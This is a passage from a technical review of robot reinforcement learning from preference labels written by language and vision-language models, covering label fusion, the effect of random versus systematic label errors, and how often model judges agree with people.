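
Wang and colleagues also tested an optional filter, in which an expert labels 15 pairs and the program drops any function whose choices differ too much from the expert's. The filter helped most with opening a drawer and walking on four legs, two tasks that PrefCLM did not complete without it.

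The filter is quite lenient. It measures agreement by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of labels. The paper codes the labels as 0 for the first segment, 1 for the second and 0.5 for a tie. If the expert chose the second segment in eight of the 15 pairs, a function that scored every segment the same would get a similarity of 0.73 and pass, because the thresholds were 0.5 and 0.6.

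### Fusing the scores

Ten functions often disagree, and a simple vote ignores how far apart their scores are. PrefCLM uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence, which lets each agent divide its belief among segment A, segment B and "undecided".

Let s(A) and s(B) be an agent's scores for the two segments. The program first converts them to shares:

a = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) and b = s(B) / (s(A) + s(B))

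It then assigns the beliefs:

undecided = φ × (1 − |a − b|)

belief in A = a × (1 − undecided)

belief in B = b × (1 − undecided)

The indecision parameter φ sets the most belief that an agent can leave undecided. Wang and colleagues used 0.3.

Suppose one agent scores the segments 8 and 2 and another scores them 4 and 6. A vote would be tied at one each. The formulas give these beliefs:

| Agent's scores | A | B | Undecided |
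|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.704 | 0.176 | 0.12 |
| 4 and 6 | 0.304 | 0.456 | 0.24 |

To combine the two agents, the program multiplies each belief of one by each belief of the other. A product counts towards A if both agents chose A, or if one chose A and the other was undecided. The same applies to B. If one chose A and the other chose B, the program throws the product away. This leaves

A: 0.704 × 0.304 + 0.704 × 0.24 + 0.12 × 0.304 = 0.419

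B: 0.176 × 0.456 + 0.176 × 0.24 + 0.12 × 0.456 = 0.177

undecided: 0.12 × 0.24 = 0.029

These figures add up to 0.625, because the agents contradicted each other on the remaining 0.375. Dividing each figure by 0.625 gives 0.67 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.05 undecided. A gets the label, because the first agent's preference was much stronger than the second's. The program adds further agents in the same way, one at a time.

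With φ at 0.3, PrefCLM always picks a winner, even when two segments are equally good. Each agent divides at least 0.7 between A and B, so A or B always gets at least 0.35, which is more than "undecided" can get. Adding agents only shrinks the undecided share.

The shares also depend on where an agent's scale starts. If the first agent had added 100 points to every score, its 8 and 2 would be 108 and 102. The gap would still be six points, but the shares would be 0.51 and 0.49, and the fused label would switch to B.

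Negative scores cause a worse problem. One of the sample walking functions deducts 100 points for a fall. If segment A scores 3 and segment B, which ends in a fall, scores −97, the formula gives A a share of −0.03 and B a share of 1.03, so B would win despite the fall. The method needs an adjustment that keeps scores positive, but the published equations do not include one.

### Do ten copies know more than one?

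In simulation, PrefCLM with ten agents performed about as well as scripted teachers on most of six tasks. It did better at pressing a button and unlocking a door, and earned somewhat less reward on the walking and running tasks. It also beat a version of Eureka that Wang and colleagues had adapted to preference learning. That version refined a single function over five rounds of 16 candidates.

They varied the number of agents on two tasks and compared fusion with majority voting. The figures below are averages over five runs at the end of training. The maximum walking score is 1,000.

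| Agents | Button, fusion | Button, vote | Walking, fusion | Walking, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4% | – | 479 | – |
| 3 | 37.3% | 31.2% | 719 | 598 |
| 10 | 74.8% | 57.9% | 847 | 760 |
| 20 | 64.0% | 50.0% | 845 | 816 |

Fusion beat voting in every case. Going from one agent to ten helped a lot, but going from ten to 20 did not improve the final results with fusion, and performance on the button task fell. The best results during training did improve, from 82.5 to 99.5 per cent for the button and from 853 to 967 for walking, so with 20 agents the robot learned to press the button almost every time and then partly lost the skill. Wang and colleagues describe the performance of ten and 20 agents as nearly the same.

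Adding agents helps only if they make different mistakes. If nine agents each judge correctly 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 90 per cent of the time. With 19 agents, the figure is 97 per cent. If all the agents make the same mistakes, the majority's accuracy stays at 70 per cent however many there are.

Copies of GPT-4o appear to share some mistakes but not all. The large improvement in walking from one agent to ten would be hard to explain if every copy made the same mistakes. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the final walking score similarly rose from 322 with one copy to 582 with three. But the published functions resemble each other. All four walking samples use the same basic criteria, and two of the four button samples give little or no credit for pressing the button. If most of the ten functions used in training had the same omission,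 fusion could not have restored the missing criterion.

Dempster's rule treats every agent as an independent piece of evidence. An agent that scores two segments 6 and 4 has a belief of 0.46 in the first. Ten identical agents with those scores produce a fused belief of 0.92, although nine of them add no information. The reward model receives only the winning label, so this exaggerated confidence does not reach it. But several agents with the same fault could still outweigh one that is right.

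Using different models should make the errors more independent, but the evidence for this is mixed. A group of GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 reached 41.2 per cent on the button task, compared with 37.3 per cent for three copies of GPT-4, but scored 642 on the walking task, compared with 719 for the copies. The models may also differ in how well they write scoring functions, so these results can't separate the effects of variety and quality.

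### Cost, inspection and blind spots

LAPP queries an LLM for labels throughout training, which costs $2.50 to $3 per run with GPT-4o mini. Jian and colleagues put the cost at $40 to $50 with the full GPT-4o. RL-SaLLM-F uses two queries to check each pair and discards pairs that fail, so it needs more than two queries for each label it keeps. If a quarter of the pairs failed, for example, it would need about 2.7.

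PrefCLM needs ten successful queries per task, plus any repairs to the code. The button task used 2,500 comparisons, or one query for every 250 labels, and further labels would take almost no extra computation. Wang and colleagues used the same numbers of comparisons as earlier studies, so their results don't show how much extra labels could improve a robot.

PrefCLM is also the easiest of the three to inspect. A researcher can read its functions and test them on a known success and a known failure, and each function returns the same result whenever it is given the same input. LAPP and RL-SaLLM-F have no fixed rule to examine. A researcher can ask the LLM to explain a label, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer, and the LLM may judge the next pair in a different way. Researchers therefore have to check these systems by examining large samples of their labels.

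A fixed rule covers only what its author thought of. If the robot finds a strange way to raise its score, PrefCLM's functions will keep rewarding that behaviour until someone requests new functions. An LLM that reads each record might detect the odd behaviour, and LAPP's changing criteria depend on this flexibility.

The reward model can also lose information that the labels contain. A PrefCLM function can evaluate smoothness over a whole segment, but the network trained on its labels scores one step at a time, so it can learn smoothness only from what single steps show, such as joint speed. LAPP's eight-step network can represent more of the motion, but eight steps are still only a small part of a long task.

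None of the three can judge what its variables leave out. A record of joint angles and foot contacts, for example, does not show whether the robot has scratched the floor or blocked someone's way. Jian and colleagues chose LAPP's variables by hand, and warn that too many make the prompt expensive and may confuse the LLM, while too few leave it without enough context.

Outside a simulator, someone also has to measure the numbers. In PrefCLM's feeding study with ten people, Wang and colleagues used a depth camera and two detection programs to locate the spoon and each person's head and mouth. If such a program misplaces the mouth by two centimetres, a scoring function will score a spoon that stops at the cheek as a success.

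## How accurate are the labels, and how much error can learning tolerate?

Label accuracy measures how well a model judges progress on a task, not how often it agrees with people. Guessing is right about half the time, and how much better a VLM does depends on the task. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) compares several VLMs on 100 pairs of images per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on more than 70 per cent of pairs in every task. Smaller open models did well only on some tasks. Phi-3.5-Vision reached 90 per cent on two Minecraft tasks, milking a cow and shearing a sheep, but was not consistently reliable across tasks. With 100 pairs, chance can move a score of 70 per cent by about nine points either way, so a test of this size cannot reliably rank models with similar scores.

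### A prompted model against a trained one

RL-VLM-F and most of its successors use general-purpose VLMs that were not trained to judge robots. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one to do so by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-4B, a fairly small VLM, on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with some of people. Their model, Robometer, takes an instruction and two eight-frame videos and picks the video that shows the task completed better. It also estimates progress at each frame of a single video, and a robot can use that estimate as its reward.

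To test it, the researchers collected six new sets of recordings and classified each attempt as failed, suboptimal or successful. They report 500 comparisons per set between attempts of different quality, and another 500 in which one of the two videos showed a task other than the one in the instruction. They ran the same test on GPT-5-mini with a prompt adapted from RL-VLM-F. The model received only the final frame of each attempt and output 0, 1 or -1.

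| Recordings | Different quality, GPT-5-mini | Different quality, Robometer | Different task, GPT-5-mini | Different task, Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC Franka | 52.1% | 75.0% | 70.7% | 100.0% |
| USC Koch | 54.4% | 79.4% | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| USC Trossen | 66.7% | 76.2% | 64.0% | 99.0% |
| USC xArm | 48.6% | 88.9% | 73.3% | 98.2% |
| MIT Franka | 54.4% | 85.4% | 55.3% | 98.4% |
| UTD SO-101 | 56.7% | 90.0% | 72.7% | 100.0% |
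| Average | 55.5% | 82.5% | 65.1% | 97.6% |

Liang and colleagues give the average gains as 27.0 and 32.4 per cent, but these are percentage points. Robometer was right about 1.5 times as often as GPT-5-mini on both tests.

On attempts of different quality, GPT-5-mini was barely better than chance. But training wasn't the only difference between it and Robometer. Robometer was given the whole attempt, while GPT-5-mini was given only the end, where a clumsy success can look the same as a clean one. The prompt also asked for the description and the label in one step, which had made RL-VLM-F's robots perform worse on most of the tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. And an answer of -1 can't match the answer key, so it presumably counted as a mistake, whereas RL-VLM-F would have dropped the pair. The results therefore show that a cheap general model with a final-frame prompt judges these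 recordings poorly, but not how a stronger model would do with the full video.

The scores for individual sets are also less precise than 500 comparisons would suggest. The USC Franka set has only 24 recordings, two for each of three quality levels in four tasks, which allows 48 pairs of unequal quality. The published scores of 52.1 and 75.0 per cent match 25 and 36 right answers out of 48, and no number of right answers out of 500 gives 52.1. With 48 pairs, chance could shift either score by 12 to 14 points. Robometer's overall lead still holds, since it scored higher on every set in both tests.

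### Training a judge without human comparisons

A program, rather than people, chose the better video in each pair used to train Robometer. Some pairs contain a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, and the program labels the success as better. Others contain videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them, and the program labels the video that matches the instruction as better. The rest pair a successful recording with a version that plays part of it backwards, so a robot that has just put a cup on a shelf appears to take it off again. The program labels the normal version as better.

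The program also tries to remove giveaways. It cuts every video to the same number of frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality. In half of the different-task pairs, both videos come from the same collection, because otherwise the background alone might reveal which video belongs to the instruction.

People still steered the robots through most of the successful attempts, and in one collection they scored how much of the task each attempt had completed. But the method doesn't need anyone to judge each pair. All of the pairs are about progress on the instruction, so they do little to train Robometer to prefer a gentle success to a rough one.

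Training on comparisons improved the model's reward as well as its choices between videos. Liang and colleagues checked whether the model's progress scores put failed, suboptimal and successful attempts in the right order, on a scale where 1 is perfect order and 0 is no relation. A version trained only to estimate progress, using successful attempts, scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Removing the reversed videos lowered it to 0.48. In simulation, robots also learned to close a drawer and a microwave faster from a version trained with comparisons and failed attempts than from versions trained without them.

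*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) had already trained a smaller judge on a similar principle. The judge learned from 45 MetaWorld tasks to rank expert attempts above attempts that stopped halfway, and those above random movement. On five tasks it had not seen, its labels matched a scripted teacher's 97.4 per cent of the time. This is well above Robometer's 82.5 per cent, but the test was easier because all 50 tasks use the same simulated arm and table.

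The VLP experiments also show that labels that contradict the scripted teacher's are not always harmful. For pressing a button, the judge disagreed with the teacher on 7 per cent of labels, its worst result. Yet with all three learning methods tested, robots trained on the judge's labels pressed the button more often than robots trained on the teacher's. With one method, they succeeded 90.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the teacher's labels. Liu and colleagues suspect that the simulator's reward does not quite capture the task. Wang and colleagues suspected the same of the cube-sweeping task. Each robot learned from only 100 labels, so luck may also have played a part.

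### An oracle with a chosen error rate

To test how label accuracy alone affects learning, Müller and Kudenko replaced their VLM in a door-opening task with an oracle, a program that has access to the correct labels and reverses them at a set rate. The correct label favoured whichever image showed the door closer to its goal position, with ties broken by the gripper's distance from the handle. For a target accuracy of 80 per cent, the oracle reversed each label with a probability of 20 per cent.

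Their robots used the labels in a more cautious way than RL-VLM-F does. Each robot had a reliable task reward of 1 for every step on which the door was at its goal position, and 0 otherwise. The learned scores served only as hints on the way there, through a technique called potential-based reward shaping:

shaped reward = task reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after an action, Φ is a score from the preference model, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot gets a bonus when the score rises and a penalty when it falls. If Φ is 0 at the end of an attempt, the discounted bonuses and penalties add up to −Φ(starting situation). This total is the same for every policy, so the bonuses and penalties can't change which policy is best, though they can make it easier or harder to find.

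Over 20 runs at each setting, robots learned faster when the labels were more accurate. Among better-than-chance labels, the benefit started at 60 per cent accuracy. Below 50 per cent, most labels were wrong, so the hints encouraged the robot to avoid the goal, and those runs tended to start out worse than runs without hints. But the robots still learned to open the door, even when every label was wrong, because they still received the task reward. They eventually did better than robots without hints, possibly because any hints at all made them explore more.

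A robot that learns only from predicted preferences has no task reward to rescue it, so this experiment shows a milder form of the problem. Müller and Kudenko also tried adding the learned score directly to the task reward, without the subtraction that makes the bonuses cancel. With labels from real VLMs, this helped on some tasks and interfered with learning on others:

| Task | VLM accuracy | Effect of adding the learned score directly |
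|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 75.3% | Helped |
| Turning on a burner | 70.2% | Interfered |
| Flipping a light switch | 60.4% | Interfered |
| Pressing a button | 59.4% | Interfered |
| Opening a window | 54.7% | Helped |

Labels that were right 55 per cent of the time helped one robot, while labels that were right 70 per cent of the time hindered another. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed in difficulty and involved two different VLMs. But overall accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether labels will help, which may be partly because the kind of mistake matters too.

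### Why random errors are tolerable

Suppose that an error-free rater would prefer segment A to segment B with probability p, and that a random fault reverses each label with probability e, the flip rate. A recorded label favours A if the rater chose A and the fault did not occur, or if the rater chose B and it did. The probability of a label for A is therefore

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

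Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

When e is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so if A was the more likely choice before the errors, it still is afterwards, but by a smaller margin. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the order reverses, as it did for the worst oracles.

The Bradley–Terry model turns a probability q into a gap between two scores, log(q / (1 − q)). With p = 0.9 and no errors, the gap is log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. At a flip rate of 0.2, the 0.9 becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and the gap shrinks to 1.05. The last column below shows how many labels it takes, compared with error-free labels, to be equally sure that A is better.

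| Flip rate | Probability of a label for A | Score gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 2.6× |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 5.9× |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 16× |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 68× |

More labels can overcome random errors, and labels from a language model are cheap, but the number needed rises steeply as the flip rate nears one half. In practice the program rarely labels the same pair twice, so the errors average out across many similar pairs.

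The errors also distort the size of the gaps. At a flip rate of 0.2, no gap can exceed log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, however obvious the right answer is. A huge improvement then looks only slightly better than a moderate one. This can matter when a robot has to trade one aspect of a task against another.

If the flip rate is known, the program can correct for it by applying the same formula to the reward model's predictions. LAPP uses this formula with e = 0.075, half of the assumed 15 per cent of random answers, because the other half will be right by luck. With the correct value of e and enough labels, the fitted gap returns to its original size.

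### Why systematic errors are different

The derivation assumes every pair has the same flip rate. Suppose a VLM is judging how far a robot has opened a drawer, but nearly always picks the image in which the gripper is holding the handle. This does little harm in most pairs, because a robot holding the handle has usually made more progress. But the VLM will nearly always pick the wrong image when one shows the gripper holding the handle of a closed drawer and the other shows a half-open drawer with the gripper beside it.

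Say that these awkward pairs make up one in eight, and that the flip rate is 0.9 for them and 0.1 for the rest. The average flip rate is then 0.2, the same as in the random case. With p = 0.9 for the better image as before, the formula gives very different results:

| Errors | Share of pairs | Flip rate | Probability of a label for the better image | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | All | 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
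| Clustered | 7 in 8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| Clustered | 1 in 8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | −1.52 |

A real reward model has to fit all the pairs at once, so its scores would be a compromise between the last two rows. But the awkward pairs push its scores in the wrong direction, and extra labels do not help. The share of labels on such pairs that favour the better image will be about 0.18, give or take 0.12 after ten labels and 0.01 after 1,000. The extra labels only give the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong ranking, in which holding a closed drawer beats opening it, and a robot trained on that reward has an incentive to grip the handle and stop there.

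Correcting for the average flip rate does not change this, because a single value of e cannot raise a probability from below one half to above it. An accuracy test on ordinary pairs would also give little warning, because the two judges in the table would get the same score.

The predictable errors that do this kind of damage are those that depend on what the robot did. By contrast, a VLM's tendency to pick the second image cancels out if the images are shown in random order.

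### Where real errors fall

Language models tend to make more mistakes when the two attempts they compare are similar. RL-VLM-F was least reliable on images showing similar progress, and *PRIMT* (2025) finds a related pattern when checking model labels against those of human experts. In that comparison, VLMs became more accurate as the two attempts looked more different, and LLMs became more accurate as the attempts differed more in how they unfolded over time.

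Mistakes on pairs of similar behaviours are fairly harmless, but a judge that is consistently wrong about a recognisable kind of behaviour does more damage. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward, the video-scoring model, often gave full marks to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. A real robot arm trained with RoboReward's scores put a bowl on a table in 55 per cent of attempts, compared with 85 per cent for one trained with Robometer's.

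Experiments that flip labels at random, such as those using Müller and Kudenko's oracle or the scripted teacher in *B-Pref* that errs at random, do not test the effect of errors concentrated on one feature. A robot that copes when 20 per cent of its labels are wrong at random may fail when the same share are wrong about one feature.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made the flip rate depend on the pair instead of keeping it constant. They started with a scripted teacher's labels for simulated walking and running robots and reversed between 10 and 40 per cent of them. In some experiments the errors fell mainly on pairs of similar segments. In others they fell on pairs in which one robot used much more force in its joints, or on the pairs that the reward model separated least clearly.

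RIME is a method designed to detect wrong labels and filter them out. A random error tends to stand out because it conflicts with the labels for similar pairs. When errors are clustered, the labels for similar pairs are wrong in the same way, so they agree with each other and a correct label may look wrong. Robots trained with RIME did much worse with some kinds of clustered error than with random errors. In most settings, methods without an explicit filter did better than RIME.

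For a two-legged walker, RIME coped better with errors clustered by joint force than with random ones, and the difference grew with the error rate. The effect of clustered errors depends on which behaviour they cover and how much the robot needs to get that behaviour right. Li and colleagues also used language models as teachers and found that the models' errors resembled the clustered kind, though they included this test only as an illustration.

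## Do models and people agree on which robot performed better?

A model's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. Both rates also need a correction for chance, because two raters who guess will still agree about half the time.

### Correcting for chance

The usual correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

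Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same overall mix of answers but gave them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a model and a person agree on 80 per cent of pairs. If each of them picks the first video half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If each picks the first video 80 per cent of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. Two raters who never looked at the videos could agree on 68 per cent of pairs if each picked the first video 80 per cent of the time.

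Raw agreement can even rank two results in the wrong order. *CHIRP* (2025) compares AI and human judgements of written answers about images. GPT-4V agreed with people 67.5 per cent of the time in one test and 63.7 per cent in the other, but kappa was higher in the second test, at 0.20 compared with 0.10.

Comparisons of robot videos can mostly avoid this problem. If the program shuffles the order and does not allow ties, a careful rater picks the first video about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50 per cent, and kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus 1.

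### How often people agree with each other

How much people agree varies widely with the raters and the question. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers used a written rubric to grade 908 successful robot runs as high, medium or low quality, and their kappa was 0.85. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues had 50 people judge each pair of clips of a simulated walker that had barely begun to learn. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was about 0.1.

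People also agree less on longer videos. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators independently marked the failures in each of 914 robot clips. Their agreement on whether a clip contained a failure (kappa) was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for those over 80 seconds. A model's score on short clips should therefore be compared with human agreement on short clips.

A single careless or unusual rater can make the range of human agreement very wide. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of driving models, treated Gemini as a fifth rater alongside four people and checked whether its kappas fell within the range of the human ones. On one question, three of the people agreed with each other with kappas of 0.64 to 0.73, but the fourth agreed with them at only about 0.26. A model with a kappa of 0.3 would have fallen within the human range on that question,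 even though this is far below the agreement among the other three people.

Agreement also depends on whether the model has to match individuals or a majority vote. A vote is usually easier to match because it removes many individual mistakes, so a model's agreement with the vote should be compared with how often one person matches it. In *$R^3$* (2026), human annotators matched their own majority on an average of 94.7 out of 100 answers to questions about robot scenes, and the three models tested matched it on 90 to 93.

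### Racing agents in Gran Turismo

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Its system has GPT-4o write reward functions and trains a separate driving agent on each of the five most promising. GPT-4.1 then compares every pair of agents, and a Bradley–Terry model ranks the agents from those choices. The next iteration starts from the top agent's reward function.

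The agents had to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Sportsmanship is hard to express as a formula, so the researchers wanted to use a model to evaluate the agents' behaviour.

To check those opinions, they picked ten iterations at random. Five agents make ten pairs per iteration, so this gave 100 pairs. Ten people who knew the game each judged 20 to 30 pairs without knowing which agent was which, and each pair had at least two raters. The last column below is calculated on the assumption that each rater chose the two sides equally often.

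| Who agreed with the human experts | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 78.54% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 with driving data and video | 74.14% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 with driving data only | 71.48% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 with video only | 62.96% | 0.26 |

Given both video and driving data (a numerical record of the car's states and actions), GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The experts, however, had only the video. When GPT-4.1 also had only the video, its agreement with them was 11 points lower. With only the driving data, it was less than three points lower.

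With only 100 pairs, the four-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the experts may be due to chance, but the 16-point gap for video alone is less likely to be.

Ma and colleagues call the agreement between experts an upper bound for the model, but it is not a strict one. Suppose each pair has a consensus answer, and each expert gives it with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

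a² + (1 − a)² = 0.785

which gives a = 0.88. A model that always gave the consensus answer would agree with an individual expert 88 per cent of the time, well above 78.5. On the same assumptions, GPT-4.1 gave the consensus answer about 82 per cent of the time. Real experts probably share some of their mistakes, so these are rough figures, but they suggest that matching the human rate would still leave room for improvement.

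Choosing well among five agents was also not enough to produce a good driver. In the main version of the system, a person commented on the best agent after each iteration, and all ten runs ended with a driver that stayed within the limits for collisions and leaving the track. When Ma and colleagues replaced the person's comments with a language model's, only three of ten runs did, even though GPT-4.1 still chose the best agent.

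These results come from a racing simulator, with one car on one track and a perfect record of everything the car does. A robot handling a towel in a kitchen has no such record, so the video-only result may better indicate how well GPT-4.1 would judge that robot. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones may extract more information from video.

### Videos of robot arms

More recent evidence on video is better. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan et al., 2026) had eight open VLMs, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters, compare videos of six robot policies. One set of videos came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 household tasks, and the other from a simulator that the researchers had matched to a real two-armed robot, with seven tasks such as stacking blocks and standing up a fallen cup.

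The VLM first describes each video separately under four headings: smoothness, continuity, success and force control. It then picks the better one from the two descriptions alone, without seeing the videos again. Three people judged 200 pairs from each set by the same four criteria, and their majority vote served as the right answer. Neither the VLM nor the people could declare a tie.

| | LIBERO | Matched simulator |
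|---|---|---|
| VLMs' agreement with the majority, average | 82.9% | 90.9% |
| Lowest and highest VLM | 78.0%, 87.0% | 88.5%, 93.0% |
| All three people agreed | 78.5% | 80.0% |

(The published average for the matched simulator is 91.9 per cent, but the eight individual figures average 90.9.)

The VLMs' scores should be compared with how often an individual annotator matched the majority vote. The rate at which all three people agreed looks lower than the VLMs' scores, but if three people choose between two videos and one dissents, the other two still match the majority. The unanimity rates therefore imply that an individual annotator matched the vote on about 93 per cent of pairs in both sets. This slightly overstates how well an annotator predicts the vote, since each one's own answer counts towards it. The VLMs were close to 93 per cent in the matched simulator and about ten points below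 it on LIBERO.

About a third of the pairs showed one success and one failure, which should be the easiest kind to judge. Wang, Ruan and colleagues do not give separate agreement rates for the other pairs, but their totals imply that the VLMs agreed with the majority on at least 74 per cent of those pairs in LIBERO and 86 per cent in the matched simulator. These minimums assume that the VLMs agreed with the majority on every success–failure pair, so any misses there would mean higher agreement on the rest.

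The VLMs were also fairly consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the descriptions in the matched-simulator set, the VLMs picked the same video 91.5 per cent of the time. But people and VLMs worked from the same list of criteria, so the results show that they apply a given standard in similar ways. Without that list, people might use different criteria, particularly if the robot were working next to them.

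### Single pairs and whole rankings

R2S-Eval uses its comparisons to rank policies, and a ranking can be right even when many of the individual choices are wrong. Suppose that people prefer policy X's video to policy Y's in 70 per cent of pairs. A model gives the same answer as people on 75 per cent of pairs, and its mistakes are equally common whichever policy people prefer. It will then choose X in

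0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6

or 60 per cent of pairs. After one comparison, it has a 60 per cent chance of putting the two policies in the right order. After 100 independent comparisons, the chance that X has won more than half is 97 per cent, and after 1,000 it is practically certain. The model is still wrong on a quarter of the single pairs.

In the R2S-Eval results, how often a VLM agreed with people was only loosely connected to how well it ranked the policies. On LIBERO, the VLM that agreed with people most often (87 per cent) produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.813 with the policies' success rates, where 1 means the order is the same. The VLM that agreed least often (78 per cent) scored 0.829. The nine-point difference in agreement made no visible difference to the ranking, although this comparison mixes two standards because the rankings were checked against success rates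 rather than a ranking by people.

Rankings are also easy to get right when the policies differ a lot. On the real robot, three of the six policies succeeded in 54 to 66 per cent of attempts and the other three in 2 to 7 per cent. A judge that could tell the good group from the bad one, but guessed the order within each at random, would get an average correlation of 0.77. The VLMs averaged 0.96 for these policies, but much of that score comes from the easy distinction between the two groups.

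Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, compared a model's ranking of robot policies with a human one. They collected 8,749 judgements from paid online workers, who watched two policies attempt the same task side by side without knowing which was which. The workers first had to pass a quiz of ten easy pairs, and they had to describe what each robot did before choosing between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the robot's progress from 0 to 100 at each frame, and the program averaged the scores over the last 30 per cent of the video.

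The two methods ranked the six policies in the same order, which is unlikely to be luck given 720 possible orders. Jangir and colleagues do not report how often Gemini's scores and the workers picked the same winner in individual pairs. Gemini also had the simulator's record of object positions and contacts. Its scores tracked human scores more closely with that record than with images alone, and GPT-4.1's choices in Gran Turismo likewise tracked human choices more closely when it had more than images.

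More comparisons do not help when the mistakes depend on the policy, just as more training labels do not help when the labels have systematic errors. In one group of environments, the Octo policy scored well by slowly lowering the robot's arm onto the workbench, where the target object happened to be in the way. Other policies made more active attempts at the task but failed and received lower scores. Jangir and colleagues found this by watching the videos. The human ranking covered a different group of environments, so it could not have revealed the problem.

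High agreement on rankings is therefore good evidence that a model can choose between finished policies, but weaker evidence that it can train one. Training labels usually compare two clips from the same policy at about the same stage, which are much more alike than videos of a good policy and a bad one.

### When people replace the scripted teacher

Metcalf and colleagues tested whether a scripted teacher is a good substitute for people. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, sometimes with scripted labels and sometimes with human labels. The human label for each pair was the majority vote of 50 people, and 2,033 people from 46 countries took part.

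In the first round, the crowd's majority vote matched the scripted teacher's label on 71 per cent of pairs for standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running. A language model that copied the scripted teacher perfectly would have agreed with people at the same rates. Some mismatches arose because the crowd often declared ties and the scripted teacher never did.

The next table shows how much reward the trained robots earned, as a share of what a robot earned when trained directly on the simulator's reward. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

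| Task | After one round of labels: people | After one round: scripted | After the last round: people | After the last round: scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Robots trained on human labels did better early in training but worse by the end. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to people's use of ties. When two clips both show a robot flailing on the floor, a tie is more accurate than a firm preference based on a tiny difference in reward. They think the human labels were less effective later because it is hard to see which of two good gaits is slightly better.

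The raters' agreement makes the second explanation less convincing. Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, so people agreed more as their labels became less useful. They may have been agreeing on qualities that the simulator's reward doesn't include. The experiment can't settle this, because the reward function that produced the scripted labels also scored the finished robots. Such a function can miss a lot, as the one-legged walker in the PEBBLE experiments showed.

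But even allowing for what the score missed, the human-trained robots had faults. The one that people had taught to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once.

The two kinds of robot could perform similarly without close agreement between people and the script. Running had the lowest rate of matching labels in the first round but also the smallest difference between the two kinds of robot. Robots trained only on the 100 pairs that the raters agreed about most scored lower than robots trained on 100 random pairs, with 0.55 compared with 0.66 for standing and 0.56 compared with 0.87 for walking. Pairs that divide the raters seem to be useful for training, perhaps because they show the reward model which differences are small.

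### How many training methods checked?

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 systems that judge robot behaviour and found three ways researchers test them. Researchers measure how closely a system agrees with human labels, how well a policy trained on its judgements performs, or how well the system holds up when a policy exploits its mistakes.

Few of the training methods that use predicted preferences have published tests comparing the model's judgements directly with people's. Of seven that report some measure of label accuracy, only *PRIMT* and *TrustRoboReward* made this comparison. The tests of RL-VLM-F (Wang and colleagues), VLP, and Müller and Kudenko's labels took the right answers from a simulator. *VLM-AR3L* used what it calls "pseudo preference labels". For Robometer, Liang and colleagues derived the right answers from the quality level of each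 recording, so people judged the attempts but did not choose between them. PrefCLM's optional filter also relies on an expert's choices, but only for a handful of pairs.

Some researchers compare models with each other rather than with people. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) tested three VLMs as judges of robot videos and kept the two that agreed most closely. This can exclude an erratic judge, but it can't reveal a mistake that the models share.

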